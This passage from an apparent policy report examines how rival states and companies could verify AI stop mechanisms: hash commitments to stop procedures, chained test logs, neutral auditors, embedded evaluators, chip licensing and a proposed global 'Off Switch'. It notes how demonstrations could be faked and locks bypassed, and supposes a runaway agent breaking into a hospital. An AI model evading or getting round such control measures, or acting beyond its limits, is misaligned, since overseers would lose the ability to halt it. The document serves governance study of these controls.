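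Demonstrations are less convincing for AI models because the host controls everything on the screen. Observers could connect their own meter to the building's power supply and watch consumption fall when the host halts the model. The host could still be running another copy elsewhere, or it could have loaded the servers with pointless calculations and stopped those instead. Observers would need to choose the model's task, and even then they would learn about only one building.

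### Committing to a document without publishing it

A state that doesn't want to show its stop procedure can still prove later that it hasn't changed the procedure. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of digits. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 binary digits.

1. The state writes its stop procedure and generates a random value of 256 binary digits.
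2. It joins the two and calculates their hash.
3. It publishes the hash and locks away the procedure and the random value.
4. Later, perhaps after an accident, it shows both to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published hash.

If the state has changed even a comma, the hashes will not match. A dishonest state could try to prepare two procedures with the same hash so that it could choose between them later, but the best general method would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

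The random value protects the secret from guessing. If the hash covered only a standard form with one blank, for the number of days between tests, a rival could hash the form with every number from 1 to 365 and see which result matched. Because the hash also covers the random value, the rival would have to guess that too, from about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

A matching hash proves that the document is the one the state committed to, but not that the procedure works. A state could commit to a procedure its own soldiers have never read. It could also publish several hashes, for strict and lax procedures, and later show the auditor whichever procedure suits it. To prevent that, the state should label each hash with one class of weapon and one period, and each revision should replace the last.

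Test records are a better use for the technique. After every test, the state adds the result to a log and publishes a hash that covers both the new entry and the previous hash. It can't then delete an old failure without changing every later hash. It could still leave out a bad result at the time of the test, so it should announce test dates beforehand. A rival could then notice a missing entry without being able to read the log. It would not know whether an entry was true, but an auditor could compare the log with maintenance records and interview the crew.

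### Auditors both sides trust

An audit combines these methods. The two governments choose an auditor, perhaps a technical institute in a neutral country, and agree on the questions it may answer. The auditor reads the hashed procedure, checks the test log, picks systems at random, and examines and tries the switch on each. It then tells the rival only whether the documents matched, how many systems stopped and how long the slowest took. The auditor does not need to see the live keys, so the owner should withhold them.

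The owner reveals much more in an audit than in a demonstration, because the auditor learns how the switch works. A rival could then bribe or hack one auditing institute instead of spying on a whole army. The rival, meanwhile, worries that the auditor is too friendly with the owner. Having both governments appoint the auditor reduces this problem, but it also lets either one block any candidate it expects to be strict.

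Engineers in nuclear arms control have looked for ways to rely less on inspectors to keep secrets. One is the information barrier, in which an instrument measures a warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light, because the detailed readings could reveal the weapon's design. Similarly, a sealed box could send a drone's stop command when an observer presses a button, then show a green light if the drone halts within the agreed time.

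The owner might fear that the box records the command, and the observer might fear that it always shows green. To address both fears, they could build several identical boxes together. The observer would pick one at random to use and take another home to dismantle. The owner would load the key only into the box in use and destroy that box's memory afterwards. This would be expensive for a small fleet of drones, and it can't detect undeclared drones.

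### Evaluators inside the company

Documents and planned tests reveal little about whether people will use a switch when stopping has significant downsides. An embedded evaluator, who is an outside assessor with employee-level access to a developer's systems and processes, could find out by reading alerts as they arrive, following the staff's decisions and watching a drill that the staff did not expect. At OpenAI on 27 June, an embedded evaluator with the right access would have seen the responders decide that the run did not need to stop.

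Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. The terms of access will determine whether those evaluators can examine stop functions. Earlier outside work at both companies was limited in scope. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring tested whether it detects trouble, but not how quickly staff can halt an agent. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

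An agreement covering stop functions would have to let evaluators examine alarms whether or not they led to a stop. It would also have to let them publish the number of drills, the results, and any refusal of access by the company. If evaluators could not report refusals, a company could move an awkward project to a separate group of servers without the public hearing of it. Evaluators might also become reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day.

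This arrangement helps the public and domestic regulators more than it helps a foreign rival. An American developer would be very unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator employee-level access, since that could expose the developer's weights and research. China would have to rely on what American or neutral evaluators publish, and armed forces are less likely than companies to let any evaluator in. Even so, a record of routine stops published by a credible evaluator would be harder to fake than a single successful demonstration.

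### Chips that need permission to run

With licensed hardware, an authority signs a licence for each numbered chip, valid for a fixed period. The chip checks the signature and stops working when the licence runs out, so nobody has to decide to press a button. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, Axios reports. The centre said versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip.

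On covered chips, the scheme would stop every copy of a model, including stolen copies. The length of the licence determines how fast they stop. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, chips will run for another 15 days on average after renewals end, which is too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into a hospital. Licences that last one minute would halt it almost immediately. But a data centre with 100,000 chips would then need 144 million renewals a day, and any interruption longer than a minute in the supply of licences would shut it down.

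Rivals would also have to agree on whose signatures the chips require. If every chip needs signatures from both the United States and China, each government can shut down the other's data centres. If one signature is enough, each can keep its own chips running and the scheme restrains neither. They could add an international body and require any two of the three signatures. Neither government could then halt the other's chips alone, but the international body would decide every dispute between them, which would give whoever controlled it enormous power.

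The larger practical problem is coverage, because chips already in use without the lock would keep running and owners of new ones might try to remove it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. A lock in American chips would therefore cover less and less of China's computing unless Chinese manufacturers added one too. China has already asked about hidden switches in the H20, so it would probably treat an American request to add a lock as the kind of trap Sullivan described. The lock would also do little about small drones, whose onboard processors are much simpler than data-centre chips.

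### An off switch for AI development

Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI before anyone knows how to control it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand, rather than a control on one system. Governments would use it to begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. The Halt would last until the field had good reason to think it could resume safely, which might take decades.

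A company that stops one of its models can start training another the same afternoon. An Off Switch would have to keep preventing that in every country. It could also be much slower than an ordinary kill switch. Governments might need weeks to agree on a Halt and inspect the data centres, whereas an operator with a runaway agent has hours at most. A country could have excellent kill switches for each of its systems but no means of joining a Halt, or the reverse.

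Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger of extinction should still want the capacity to halt. The same monitoring and enforcement could help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, and having the capacity does not oblige anyone to use it. This is a fair argument for preparing, but governments would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to restrict their use, and they could keep those powers for other purposes.

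The paper concedes part of this by rating the risk of bad "lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship, as middling under an Off Switch and Halt. It rates the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low. It rates at least one risk as high under each of its three alternatives. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they start from the view that human extinction is the likely result of continuing as now. A reader who thinks extinction unlikely will give more weight to the drawbacks the researchers list, which include a delay in AI's benefits and the difficulty of building the Off Switch.

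Barnett and Scher consider an alternative they call "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them. Each country would in effect hold a switch for the other's programme. This alternative is especially relevant to rivals who want to hide how their systems stop. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see the project and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, and they worry that it would become unstable if projects became harder to see or sabotage.

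Verification is among the least finished parts of the Off Switch. The paper lists about 400 research questions about AI governance, including which computing power governments would have to monitor after a Halt and how they could tell whether a known data centre was complying. Cheating would get easier if developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips, because a secret site could be smaller. The more closely inspectors examine a data centre's computations, the more they may learn about its owner's commercial and military work. Inspectors who only count chips would learn less about that work, but they couldn't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

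Neither government appears ready for any of this. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Sharing the hash of a stop procedure would fit that description, as would inviting the other side to watch an unarmed drone land on command.
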